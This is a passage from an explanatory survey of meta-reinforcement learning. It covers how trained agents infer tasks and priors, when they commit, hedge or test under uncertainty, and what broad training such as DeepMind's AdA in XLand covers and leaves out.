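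### Where training falls short

The argument requires that some setting of the weights produces the ideal behaviour and that training finds it. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) call these conditions realizability and convergence in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*.

Realizability requires memory, because the right prediction depends on what came before. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory cannot in general approach the Bayesian ideal, however large the network. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with networks that received only the last few observations, short windows made performance dramatically worse. With enough memory, networks can learn quite difficult inference. In the 2023 experiments, an LSTM predicting coin flips whose bias changed at unannounced moments matched an algorithm that is optimal for the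 distribution of changes it had trained on.

Convergence can fail even when the network seems large enough. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the simulation test on harder problems, some of which did require the agent to give up reward for information. In its "oracle bandit", one of ten levers gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh lever gives 1 or less, but the amount identifies the good lever. A reward of 0.3, for example, means that lever 3 is the good one. The ideal agent pulls the eleventh lever first and then keeps pulling the lever it indicates.

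An RL² agent learned to pull the eleventh lever at the start but didn't consistently use the information this revealed. A second agent, built much like VariBAD, learned the ideal policy. It had layers of the same sizes, plus a decoder that predicted the next observation and reward. The RL² agent was therefore probably large enough to represent the ideal policy, but training on reward alone didn't produce it.

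When the RL² agent obtained the answer and then pulled a different lever, the evidence in its context was decisive, but its inference procedure didn't reliably turn that evidence into the right action. An observer might mistake this failure for a preference for that lever or a strong prior in its favour.

Kuo and colleagues also used the Tiger problem, in which one door hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for a noisy hint about where the tiger is, at a penalty of 1. Both kinds of agent came close to the ideal return in the easier versions. In the hardest version, where the hints were less reliable and the tiger could move, only the agent that learned to predict came close.

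Trained agents can also be too sure of what they have inferred. Many recurrent agents represent the task as a single best guess instead of a distribution. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated the uncertainty implicit in such agents and found them overconfident. In the two-place example, suppose A gives a reward in 70% of tasks but the agent acts as if the figure were 85%. It would skip the test and get an average reward of 0.7 instead of 0.8.

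### Deployment tasks outside the training mix

The argument also assumes that deployment tasks come from the training distribution. If deployment has the same tasks in different proportions, evidence can correct the prior. Ortega and colleagues show that an ideal predictor's total extra loss, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, is at most −log P, where P is the prior probability of the true task. If P is one in a thousand, the limit is about ten bits, however long the sequence is.

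An agent that chooses its own evidence doesn't have this protection. A predictor sees the next coin flip whatever it predicted, but an agent's prior can stop it from looking. The two-place agent trained at p = 0.9 goes straight to A, which ends the task. If A is rewarded in only 30% of deployment tasks, the agent gets an average reward of 0.3 and never runs the test that would have raised it to 0.8.

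If the prior gives a task zero probability, Bayes' rule gives it zero posterior probability too, whatever the agent observes. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) therefore limits its theoretical predictions to deployed environments that the training distribution could have produced. The behaviour that generated the training data also matters, as it did with the logs from the blue and yellow circles. A network may have trained on the right task and still meet a context that no policy in training led to.

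Evidence in the context can select a task from the prior, but it can't always replace one prior with another. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained networks on coins with every bias equally likely. They then searched for a prompt, a short input placed before the flips, that would adapt the networks to a new situation. For a single coin that lands on heads 20% of the time, they found a prompt that made the predictions optimal, using freely adjustable vectors instead of actual flips. They found no optimal prompt for a coin whose bias could be either 0.2 or 0.8, although both biases were within the training range. A longer run of evidence concentrates these networks' posterior around one bias, whereas this situation requires two separate peaks. Retraining the weights solved the problem.

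A robot chef could have the same difficulty. Suppose it trained on customers whose tastes were spread evenly from mild to hot, and now cooks for a household where one person likes mild food and the other likes hot. If it assumes they share a single taste, it would infer from the meals each of them liked that they prefer medium food, which neither wants.

Designers can train a network to infer the prior as well. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a network data from 20 related tasks before the one it has to solve. All of them share a prior, which varies between groups of tasks. In the two-place example, an agent that saw 20 earlier tasks in which the reward was nearly always at B could start the next one with a preference for B. The range of priors it learns to recognise still comes from training, and the paper tests priors inside and outside that range separately.

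### Reaching beyond the training tasks

RL² agents that had trained on a thousand mazes could find their way through new ones. Taken literally, the argument implies that no agent should cope with a task it never trained on, because a Bayes-optimal agent for those thousand mazes would assume that it was always in one of them. Such agents therefore seem to use a broader prior than the list of tasks they trained on.

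*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured when this happens. Each task was a hidden vector w of eight numbers, and each example consisted of a random input x and an output y equal to w·x plus noise. A transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew M vectors from a Gaussian distribution and used only those in training.

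They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The *memorising* predictor uses the M training vectors as its prior. It estimates w as

Σ w_i exp(−E_i / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

where E_i is the total squared error of training vector w_i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. In other words, it averages the training vectors and gives more weight to those that fit. The *generalising* predictor uses the whole Gaussian as its prior, so any vector is possible. Its estimate is that of ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the numbers in w small.

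With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. It moved towards ridge regression as the number of vectors grew, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. More training on the same vectors made the transformer more like the memorising predictor below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though in the latter case memorising would have given a lower training loss.

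Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was just remembering its tasks imprecisely. They gave the memorising predictor a blurred version of each training vector and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

The threshold depends on both the network and the tasks. In a smaller transformer, it fell to between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, also lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of dimensions increased from 8 to 16, and again from 16 to 32.

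The title's "non-Bayesian" means non-Bayesian with respect to the list of training vectors. Above the threshold, the transformer's behaviour is close to Bayes-optimal for the distribution that produced the list. An agent on the circle could search only a few remembered goal positions if its prior is the list, or the entire circumference if its prior is the underlying distribution. Predicting which goal it will infer therefore requires knowing which prior it has learned as well as its training tasks.

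A possible explanation is that training trades accuracy against simplicity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models a transformer's behaviour as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors, with weights that depend on each one's loss and complexity. A memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while a generalising predictor's doesn't.

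Memorising has an advantage when there is little evidence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors for sequences of symbols that come from one of 128 hidden sources. A predictor that had memorised the sources could come close to its best performance after about 100 symbols, while one that had to estimate the source from scratch needed about 10,000 to do comparably well.

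The prior may also change during training. Below their threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw transformers move towards ridge regression early in training and then back towards memorising. Above it, they saw no reversal, even after two million steps. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a simplified model of training. With ten training prompts, the loss on new prompts rose during training, while with 100 it fell throughout.

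*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) offers a different account of the high-diversity case. Its theory concerns artificial documents, each generated from a mixture of hidden topics. If there are enough topics, a general solution emerges first and remains stable for a while. A specialised solution then replaces it, which takes longer with more topics. If the same is true of the regression experiments, high diversity only postpones memorising, and two million steps weren't enough to reach it. In that case, two checkpoints of an agent from one training run could start the same task with different priors.

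A large number of tasks isn't enough if they are all similar. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) also trained transformers on linear regression, but drew the hidden vectors from a cap on the surface of a sphere. They varied the cap's half-angle, measured from its centre to its edge, from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere). With half-angles below about 120°, the transformers did well only on vectors inside the cap. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere. The ideal Bayesian predictor for a cap can't generalize this way because its prior gives no weight to vectors outside the cap, and the transformers clearly outperformed it on those vectors.

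How impressive this result is depends on the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, which most experiments used, a 120° cap already covers about 94% of the sphere's surface. In three dimensions it covers 75%, and the threshold was still close to 120°. Noise in the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°, while changing the number of layers made no difference.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of training vectors and the width of the cap across 480 models. Models trained on few vectors did badly on all new tasks. Those trained on many vectors from a narrow cap learned to solve new tasks within the cap but not outside it. Only models trained on many vectors from a wide cap did well both inside and outside the cap. So adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't necessarily widen the range of goals an agent can infer.

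Given only a few examples, transformers trained on narrow caps did predict better on their own kind of task than ordinary least squares, which favors no vector in advance. An agent facing an ambiguous task also has little evidence but must act. A strong prior helps it if the task is familiar and misleads it otherwise.

Other work confirms that networks can solve tasks that had zero probability in training, but only if those tasks differ from the training tasks in certain ways. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves such a result for tasks in low-dimensional subspaces and finds the same effect in GPT-2-style transformers. However, Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers largely failed because the inputs came from a new distribution, the rule connecting inputs to outputs changed, or the hidden vectors were at right angles to those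 in training.

All of these experiments concern prediction, and diversity may help less when an agent has to act. In regression, every example carries some information about the hidden vector, even when the task is unfamiliar. The two-place agent, however, has to choose before it sees any sign of the new loss. Training it on thousands of different places and payoffs would still give it no reason to give up reward for the test if wrong choices never reduced its reward in training.

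## Committing, hedging and testing under uncertainty

An agent that can't tell which task it is in still has to act, and it has four broad options. It can *commit* to the most likely task and act as if that task were certain. It can *hedge* by picking a candidate task at random, with probability proportional to its belief in each, and acting on that one. It can *play safe* with an action that is tolerable in every candidate task. Or it can *test*, which means sacrificing some reward to learn more. The agent choosing between two places could do this by giving up 0.2 of reward.

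### When each response pays

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a pair of tasks that amounts to a choice between two levers. In task A, the left lever earns 1 and the right lever loses 2. In task B, the payoffs are reversed. Pulling neither lever earns 0 in both tasks.

Suppose the agent has a single choice and believes with probability p that it is in task A. The left lever is then worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. If the agent can also pay 0.2 for a test that reveals the task, the average returns are as follows:

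| Belief in task A | Commit to A | Hedge | Play safe | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.8 |

Testing is best when it reduces reward by less than the agent expects to lose by acting without knowing the task. At p = 0.8, an agent that commits gets 0.6 less on average than one that knows the task, so it should take a test that reduces its reward by 0.2. At p = 0.95, the expected loss is only 0.15, so the agent should commit. If there is no test, the agent should play safe by leaving the levers alone whenever p is between 1/3 and 2/3. This is the wrong action in both tasks, so an agent that considered only actions that are optimal in some candidate task would never find it.

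A high probability that an action is best doesn't by itself justify committing to it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an action can be optimal in nearly every candidate task and still do worse than choosing at random. Suppose pulling a lever earns 1 in 99% of tasks and loses 199 in the rest. An agent that always pulls it loses 1 per turn on average, while an agent that tosses a coin to decide loses half as much.

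Their proof concerns agents without memory. An agent with memory could pull the lever once and stop if it loses. The first pull still loses 1 on average, but every later step earns 0.99, so trying the lever is worthwhile if the agent has at least three steps. A risky action can therefore also serve as a test, and its value depends on how much time is left to use the result. Zintgraf and colleagues write that a Bayes-optimal agent explores only as far as exploring raises its expected return within the time available.

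Hedging never beats the best single action in a one-off choice, because its return is an average of the returns of the actions it mixes. It can help an agent that has to guess repeatedly and can't remember its guesses. In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing 1 for each wrong guess. With memory, the best policy is to try the labels from most to least likely. Without memory, the agent should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief that the label is correct.

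If two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that tries the likelier one first and then the other makes 0.1 wrong guesses on average. An agent following the square-root rule chooses them 75% and 25% of the time and averages 0.6 wrong guesses. Choosing each label in proportion to its probability averages one wrong guess, the same as tossing a coin. An agent without memory that always chooses the likelier label does worst, because in one case out of ten that label is wrong and the agent keeps choosing it.

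Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard RL agent to label 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. They also tried a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and another that ruled out labels it had already tried. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the two modified versions did better on new ones. Training left the choice between these procedures ambiguous, because an agent that has learned the right label for every training picture gets no reward for knowing what to do after a mistake.

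Some meta-RL agents are designed to hedge through *posterior sampling*. The agent draws one task from its posterior, follows the best policy for that task for an episode, updates its belief and draws again. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives PEARL as an example. The method is popular because planning for one known task is much easier than planning for all of them at once, but it can waste time. On VariBAD's grid, the agent would pick a possible goal cell, walk straight there and then pick another, often crossing cells it had already ruled out. Zintgraf and colleagues found that posterior sampling took six episodes to match an agent that knew the goal, while the ideal searcher matched it from the second episode and VariBAD from the third.

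Posterior sampling at least keeps to one guess for a whole episode. Suppose an agent must make ten left-or-right choices in a row, and the goal is at the end of either the all-left or the all-right path. If it tosses a coin at every junction, its chance of reaching the goal is 1 in 1,024. If it tosses a coin at the first junction and then keeps the same direction, the chance is 1 in 2. The agent needs to be random only where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues use a tree of this kind to show why adding randomness everywhere, a common way to make RL agents more robust, can fail badly.

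### Why agents learn to test too little

Training can teach an agent to skip testing that would help it on new tasks. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice, the robot can learn to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If the robot would misread more than 5% of new maps, peeking is better in a new zoo, but the robot has learned not to peek.

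An agent may not learn to test even when testing would raise its return in training. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) shows that leading meta-RL methods fail to train when exploring means giving up immediate reward, even on simple bandit problems. A likely reason is that an agent can't use what a test reveals early in training, so testing only lowers its return and training discourages testing before the agent learns to use the results. The paper trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, then combines them. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that a single network can learn complicated exploration, but that this may take a curriculum of easier tasks and a very large amount of training.

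### A key that stops working

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in a text game where the ideal behaviour can be calculated exactly. One to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest, for example, comes with a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. When the key fails, the game gives the same message, "nothing", whether the cause is bad luck or a changed lock.

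If a fraction v of locks have changed, the probability of a change after k failures with the key is

π(k) = v / [ v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k ]

where 0.2^k is the probability that an unchanged lock would fail k times in a row. With v = 0.05, the ideal belief in a change rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

Suppose the agent has one attempt left. The key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The threshold is below one half because the key can fail even if the lock hasn't changed. With v = 0.05, the ideal agent tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

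The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games by a scripted Bayesian player. After k failures, this player switched to the hammer with probability π(k), so it hedged in exact proportion to its belief. The models learned to predict its moves and therefore to hedge as it did. The researchers then trained the models further with RL, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limit of four to seven moves. The limit often made the choice after a few failures the last one that mattered. The table gives the probability that the models put on the hammer before and after this reward training:

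| Share of locks that change | Failures so far | Ideal belief in a change | Hammer, before | Hammer, after | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Reward training moved the models towards the better tool in each case, even though the key wins most games. On new problems, the models closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between their earlier behaviour and the optimal policy.

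Reward training also changed what an observer can learn from the models' choices. Before training, the probability of choosing the hammer was a good estimate of the belief that the lock had changed. Afterwards, a 10% chance of choosing the hammer no longer meant a 10% belief in a change. The same evidence still warranted the same belief, but training had changed how the models acted on that evidence.

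### When the right action is too rare to learn

In the games shown to these models, the player had often switched at the right moment. To make that rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second player, who kept trying the key until it failed four times. The share of changed locks stayed at 5%, so the ideal policy stayed the same.

Models learned the switch in 21 of 30 runs of reward training when the training games showed it in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but in none of 90 runs when the games showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer. Reward training even removed a quarter to a half of the small probability the models had given the hammer, because they kept winning games with the key and almost never had a chance to win with the hammer.

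In 138 of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine tested pairs of obstacle and tool. In 53 runs it learned to switch for all nine, and in only 19 did it learn to switch for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a certain obstacle during reward training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The models that learned to switch had evidently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures.

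Whether a run learned this habit depended on how often the RL algorithm had a success to learn from. The algorithm, GRPO, lets the model make several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the group teaches nothing. A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does this with probability q, a group of N attempts contains such a win with probability

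1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before reward training began. A run had even odds of learning to switch when this number was about 35. One run in ten learned to switch when it was about 10, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

The number of successful groups explains why large groups did worse with the same number of attempts. Suppose that 5% of locks have changed and that each attempt at a changed lock has a 1% chance of winning with the hammer. Dividing 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 would produce about 50 successful groups on average. Groups of 256 would produce only about 18, because several wins in one group still count once. In the experiments, agents learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 and in 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

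Some models that had failed to learn the switch succeeded with a larger budget. The researchers gave the models that had seen the switch in 1 of 232 decisions four or eight times as much reward training, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, close to the 15.1 expected from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that a model would need about 40 times the original budget for a 50% chance of learning it. Showing the model the same problems repeatedly also helped, since each repetition forms a new group. Splitting the budget into restarts hurt, because each restart discarded progress towards the first successes. Without restarts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch, but when the researchers divided the same budget into eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 did so in any of them.

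The task distribution alone doesn't determine how an agent responds to an ambiguous failure, since all of these models faced the same mix of changed and unchanged locks. A model that keeps turning the key after three failures may seem to have a strong prior that locks don't change, when its reward training actually had too few successful switches to reinforce. Near the threshold, two runs with the same settings can produce opposite behaviour, so testing a single trained agent may mislead in either direction.

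The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the recipe in twelve ways, including the learning rate and model size. The number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems every time, but how many groups a run needed varied. Their largest model had only 85 million parameters, and they tested only one family of RL algorithms. They also tested OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained language model, on single decisions. After one failure, it switched 95% of the time where its prior for the usual tool was weak and 74% where it was strong. It couldn't play whole games reliably enough for reward training, so nobody yet knows whether the number of successful groups also predicts the outcome for pretrained language models.

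### Answering before the evidence is in

In the key game, the agent had to decide when to give up on a familiar action. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the decision to stop looking. In one of its tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4. Guessing now succeeds half the time. Lifting one more cup would show where the cylinder is, and the delay would discount the reward only slightly, so the agent should clearly lift another cup before guessing.

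Three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often guessed even when they had correctly stated that several answers were still possible. The researchers had told them to answer only once the evidence identified the answer, and to list the remaining possible answers before each action. When the evidence was insufficient and a model's list named several answers, the model still committed to one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the benchmark.

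Training with two standard RL methods that rewarded correct final answers didn't fix this, and it lowered average accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 percentage points. Such a reward treats a lucky guess the same as an answer backed by evidence, and it gives no credit for a careful search that ends in a mistake. By the end of GRPO training, between 19% and 53% of the groups also contained no winning episode, so the model learned nothing from them, as in the key game.

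Sin and colleagues instead relied on the simulator's built-in rules, which let it calculate the exact posterior over the hidden answer after every step. A teacher program looks ahead from this posterior and assigns a probability to each possible action. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the action it took. When cups 2 and 4 are both still possible, lifting either one scores about 0, while naming cup 4 scores about −7.4, even if the cylinder is there.

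This raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average. The share of episodes in which the agent answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on the games it had trained on, from 0.4% to 12% on unfamiliar visual puzzles, and from 36% to 74% on unfamiliar tasks in simulated kitchens. Evidence counted as sufficient when the leading answer had a posterior probability of at least 0.95 or, in the kitchens, when the agent had seen everything the task required. The models now committed on at most 2.2% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and the models' own line still named several answers.

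The trained models improved almost entirely because they stopped later. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before training, and each step gathered about as much information. Their written beliefs were more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others. Training changed how the models acted on their inferences but did not consistently improve the inferences themselves.

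Rewarding the written belief directly was a poor substitute. In one comparison, the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model with and without an extra reward for writing an accurate line. On the training games, the extra reward raised the share of lines that named exactly the right set of answers from 39% to 57%. But accuracy on those games stayed about the same, at 35.9% against 35.3%, and on the kitchen tasks it fell from 55.5% to 45.8%. The model had learned to answer almost every time its line named a single answer, whether or not the evidence had ruled out the others. When the researchers rewarded only the line and not the action, accuracy on the familiar games was no better than it was without training, and accuracy on the other two benchmarks was lower.

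The choice of judge also affects the results. In another version, a language model that was given the hidden answer judged the agent's stated beliefs. This raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on average, but the agents still gave 56% to 83% of their answers too early. If the cylinder is under cup 4, such a judge rewards the agent for claiming so, even when the evidence makes cup 2 equally likely.

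Sin and colleagues also found that some agents failed to stop testing in time. In MineSweeper, where many moves reveal nothing useful, the trained agents often continued until they ran out of moves. Across the training games, they ended 19% of episodes without an answer, compared with 7% for the untrained models. The method also needs a simulator with known rules to calculate the posterior, and many practical tasks don't have one. A language-model agent working for a person may have a different kind of test, since it can ask what the person wants.

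### Treating ignorance as known odds

A Bayes-optimal agent treats a gamble with known odds the same as one whose odds it has to assume. Suppose one box contains ten marbles worth 0, a second contains five marbles worth 1 and five worth −1, and a third contains ten blue marbles of unknown value. If a blue marble is equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or 1 under the agent's prior, a marble from any box has an expected value of zero, so the agent is indifferent between the three boxes.

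Decision theorists call this *ambiguity neutrality*, using "ambiguity" to mean that the probabilities themselves are unknown. People are often averse to ambiguity in this sense, and *Beyond Bayes-optimality* recounts Daniel Ellsberg's argument that no single prior can explain why. People tend to avoid an urn with an unknown mix of red and green marbles both when only green marbles pay and when only red ones do. Expecting mostly red marbles would explain avoiding the urn in the first case, but it would be a reason to choose the urn in the second.

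A set of several priors can explain this behaviour. A cautious agent calculates the expected reward of each action under every prior in the set and judges the action by the worst result:

value(a) = min over priors P in the set of E_P [ reward from a ]

This rule is cautious. As evidence accumulates, the different priors lead to similar beliefs, and the rule becomes ordinary maximisation of expected return.

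People disagree about whether this caution is rational. Some argue that an agent that can't settle on a prior is deficient, and that its caution lowers its average reward. Others argue that it isn't sensible to act confidently on a made-up prior. For a meta-learned agent, caution can only lower the average return as long as its tasks come from the training distribution, but in an unfamiliar task its prior may be wrong.

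Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues changed meta-training so that agents would respond to unfamiliarity. They first trained 20 agents separately, each from different random weights, to choose between two urns of red, white and green marbles. The agents agree on familiar urns because training has taught them all the same values, but their estimates tend to diverge on unfamiliar ones. The researchers then froze these agents and trained another network, the *top policy*, to make the choices. It received only the average and spread of the 20 agents' estimates for each urn, not the marbles themselves. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 agents had never seen.

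The test introduced yellow marbles, which no part of the system had seen before. The more yellow marbles an urn contained, the more the 20 estimates differed. If blue marbles had carried a penalty in training, the top policy increasingly avoided urns with yellow marbles and chose one that was certain to give no reward. If blue marbles had carried a reward, it increasingly chose the urns with yellow marbles. The results were similar when the agents had to discover the contents of the urns by drawing marbles, and when they walked around a small grid collecting marbles. In the grid, the cautious agents picked up fewer of the unfamiliar marbles but also slightly fewer of the familiar good ones, because they detoured around everything new.

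The method requires running 20 trained agents and the top policy at every step. Designers must also supply unfamiliar examples and decide what they are worth. The top policy generalises from these examples to anything that makes the estimates diverge, so agents whose blue marbles were good will seek unknown things in general. If designers let the top policy see the marbles as well, it could adapt its caution to the situation, but it might then learn to ignore the 20 agents and lose its ability to recognise novelty. Grau-Moya and colleagues left that problem to future work, and there appears to be no direct follow-up.

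Ghosh and colleagues had earlier used several policies for a different purpose, to maximise expected return on new video-game levels. Their method therefore neither seeks nor avoids ambiguity for its own sake. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of the same game's levels and penalised each for straying from a combined policy, which favours any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. The method clearly outperformed a standard agent in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard agent did worse on new mazes than it had before training, when it moved at random. The combined policy avoided this decline.

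Both methods depend on the separately trained policies disagreeing when they should be uncertain. But networks with the same design and training tasks may extrapolate in the same way. If 20 agents trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, most might run past a coin placed elsewhere. Their estimates would agree, and the top policy would get no signal that anything was unfamiliar.

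## What very broad training covers and what it leaves out

Twenty agents trained on the same narrow set of levels may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. One remedy is to train agents on so many kinds of task that they meet few unfamiliar situations at deployment. DeepMind tried this in 2023 with its Adaptive Agent (AdA), which Hoppmann and Scholz still treated as the representative generalist meta-RL agent in 2026.

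### A world with 10^40 tasks

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds with walls, plateaus and movable objects. The objects are mostly cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple or yellow. A goal is a single condition, such as "the player holds a black cube" or "the yellow sphere is not near the purple pyramid". AdA earns reward while the condition is true.

The tasks are hard because *production rules* change the objects. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* estimates that goals and rules can combine into at least 10^40 tasks, even with tight limits on the number of objects and rules.

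The task generator picks a goal at random. It then adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence to create the objects the goal mentions. It also adds up to ten distracting objects, along with dead-end rules that can use up something the player needs. Finally, it hides some information about the rules. It may hide a whole rule, one object wherever it appears in the rules, or the relation that triggers a rule.

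In training, AdA had one to six episodes in each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory from one episode to the next. It receives first-person images as input. Its memory is a transformer that holds about 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest episodes. When the researchers tried a recurrent network without attention instead, it failed to adapt. Training the single-player version took about five weeks on 64 specialised chips.

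### What AdA is told and what it must infer

At every step, AdA receives its goal as six numbers, which specify the relation, whether the goal negates it, and the shape and colour of each of the two objects. AdA therefore mostly infers how the world works rather than what its designers want. Its rewards confirm that it has met the goal but add little information about what the goal is.

Four of the hand-made test tasks show what the agent still has to discover. They share the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules, so the agent can't tell them apart at the start. In one, the agent has to bring two objects of the same colour together. In another, it must trigger three rules in order. A third has two dead ends that make the goal impossible if the agent takes them. In the fourth, the agent must first destroy a black sphere, which would otherwise destroy the yellow cube that the agent needs.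 These tasks are ambiguous in the sense used here because they call for different behaviour, but the ambiguity is only about the dynamics.

Even a stated goal doesn't fully determine where AdA goes. In another pair of tasks, the player sees a cube at the start, loses sight of it and then reaches a fork, with the yellow cube to the right and the black cube to the left. AdA did worse in its first few episodes when its goal was the yellow cube than when it was the black one. In the run with the yellow goal that the researchers illustrate, it went to the black cube. They suggest that training gave AdA a preference for either black cubes or things on its left. The goal's colour and side both change between the two tasks, so the results can't show which. After a demonstration of the correct route in the first episode, AdA went to the yellow cube in the second.

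### How well AdA adapts

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that it had not trained on. They gave it 1 to 13 episodes on each task and scored only the last one. More episodes improved AdA's score on over 80% of the tasks, and the biggest gain came from the second episode.

The researchers also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-made tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Each person attempted each test task under only one episode limit, because the researchers couldn't clear a person's memory between attempts. Both AdA's and the people's median scores rose with more episodes, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. Raw scores are harder to compare because the people reported lag in the game.

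The comparison tested how quickly people and AdA learn the rules. People could read the goal on the screen and AdA received it in code, so the results can't show whether AdA would choose the same goal as a person if the evidence fitted two goals.

The "Spacer Tool" task shows a limit of broad training. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting them or touching them with its body destroys them, so it has to push them with a third object. People could solve this task, but AdA couldn't, even after a person demonstrated the solution. The researchers note that tasks like this are extremely rare in XLand. The generator could in principle produce 10^40 tasks, but AdA rarely trained on ones in which one object is a tool for moving another.

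The researchers measured the effect of breadth by training agents on two pools of tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 sets of goals and rules, for 200 million tasks. The larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets, for 25 billion. Agents of the same size scored higher on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the difference was clearest on the tasks they found hardest and for the larger of the two networks. These agents trained for 25 billion steps, and even the shortest episode takes 75 steps, so they practised on little more than 1% of the larger pool at most, and the benefit must have come from the variety of its tasks.

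The variety of the worlds mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers kept the goals, rules and objects but used a single empty room with 5,000 different starting arrangements. Beyond a certain size, larger networks did worse on new tasks. With 4,000 different worlds, performance kept improving up to the largest network tested. The two sets of agents learned from different teacher networks at the start of training, so the variety of the worlds may not explain the whole difference. But the result agrees with the regression experiments of Goddard and colleagues, where adding similar tasks didn't widen the range a network could handle.

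AdA also didn't adjust its exploration to the time available. It receives the number of episodes remaining, and a Bayes-optimal agent might explore more boldly in the first of eight episodes than when it has only one. AdA's first-episode scores were almost identical in both cases. The researchers say that this could be the best policy for XLand, or that training may have discouraged bold exploration by counting the rewards in every episode and discounting later rewards.

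### Agents that have to find the goal

Later agents do have to infer the goal. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the main ideas of XLand as a much faster grid world and, by design, hides both the rules and the goal from the agent. In one task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns the two into a red circle, and the goal is to put the red circle next to a green one. If the agent puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can no longer succeed in that episode. The agent has to learn all of this from its rewards and the effects of its actions.

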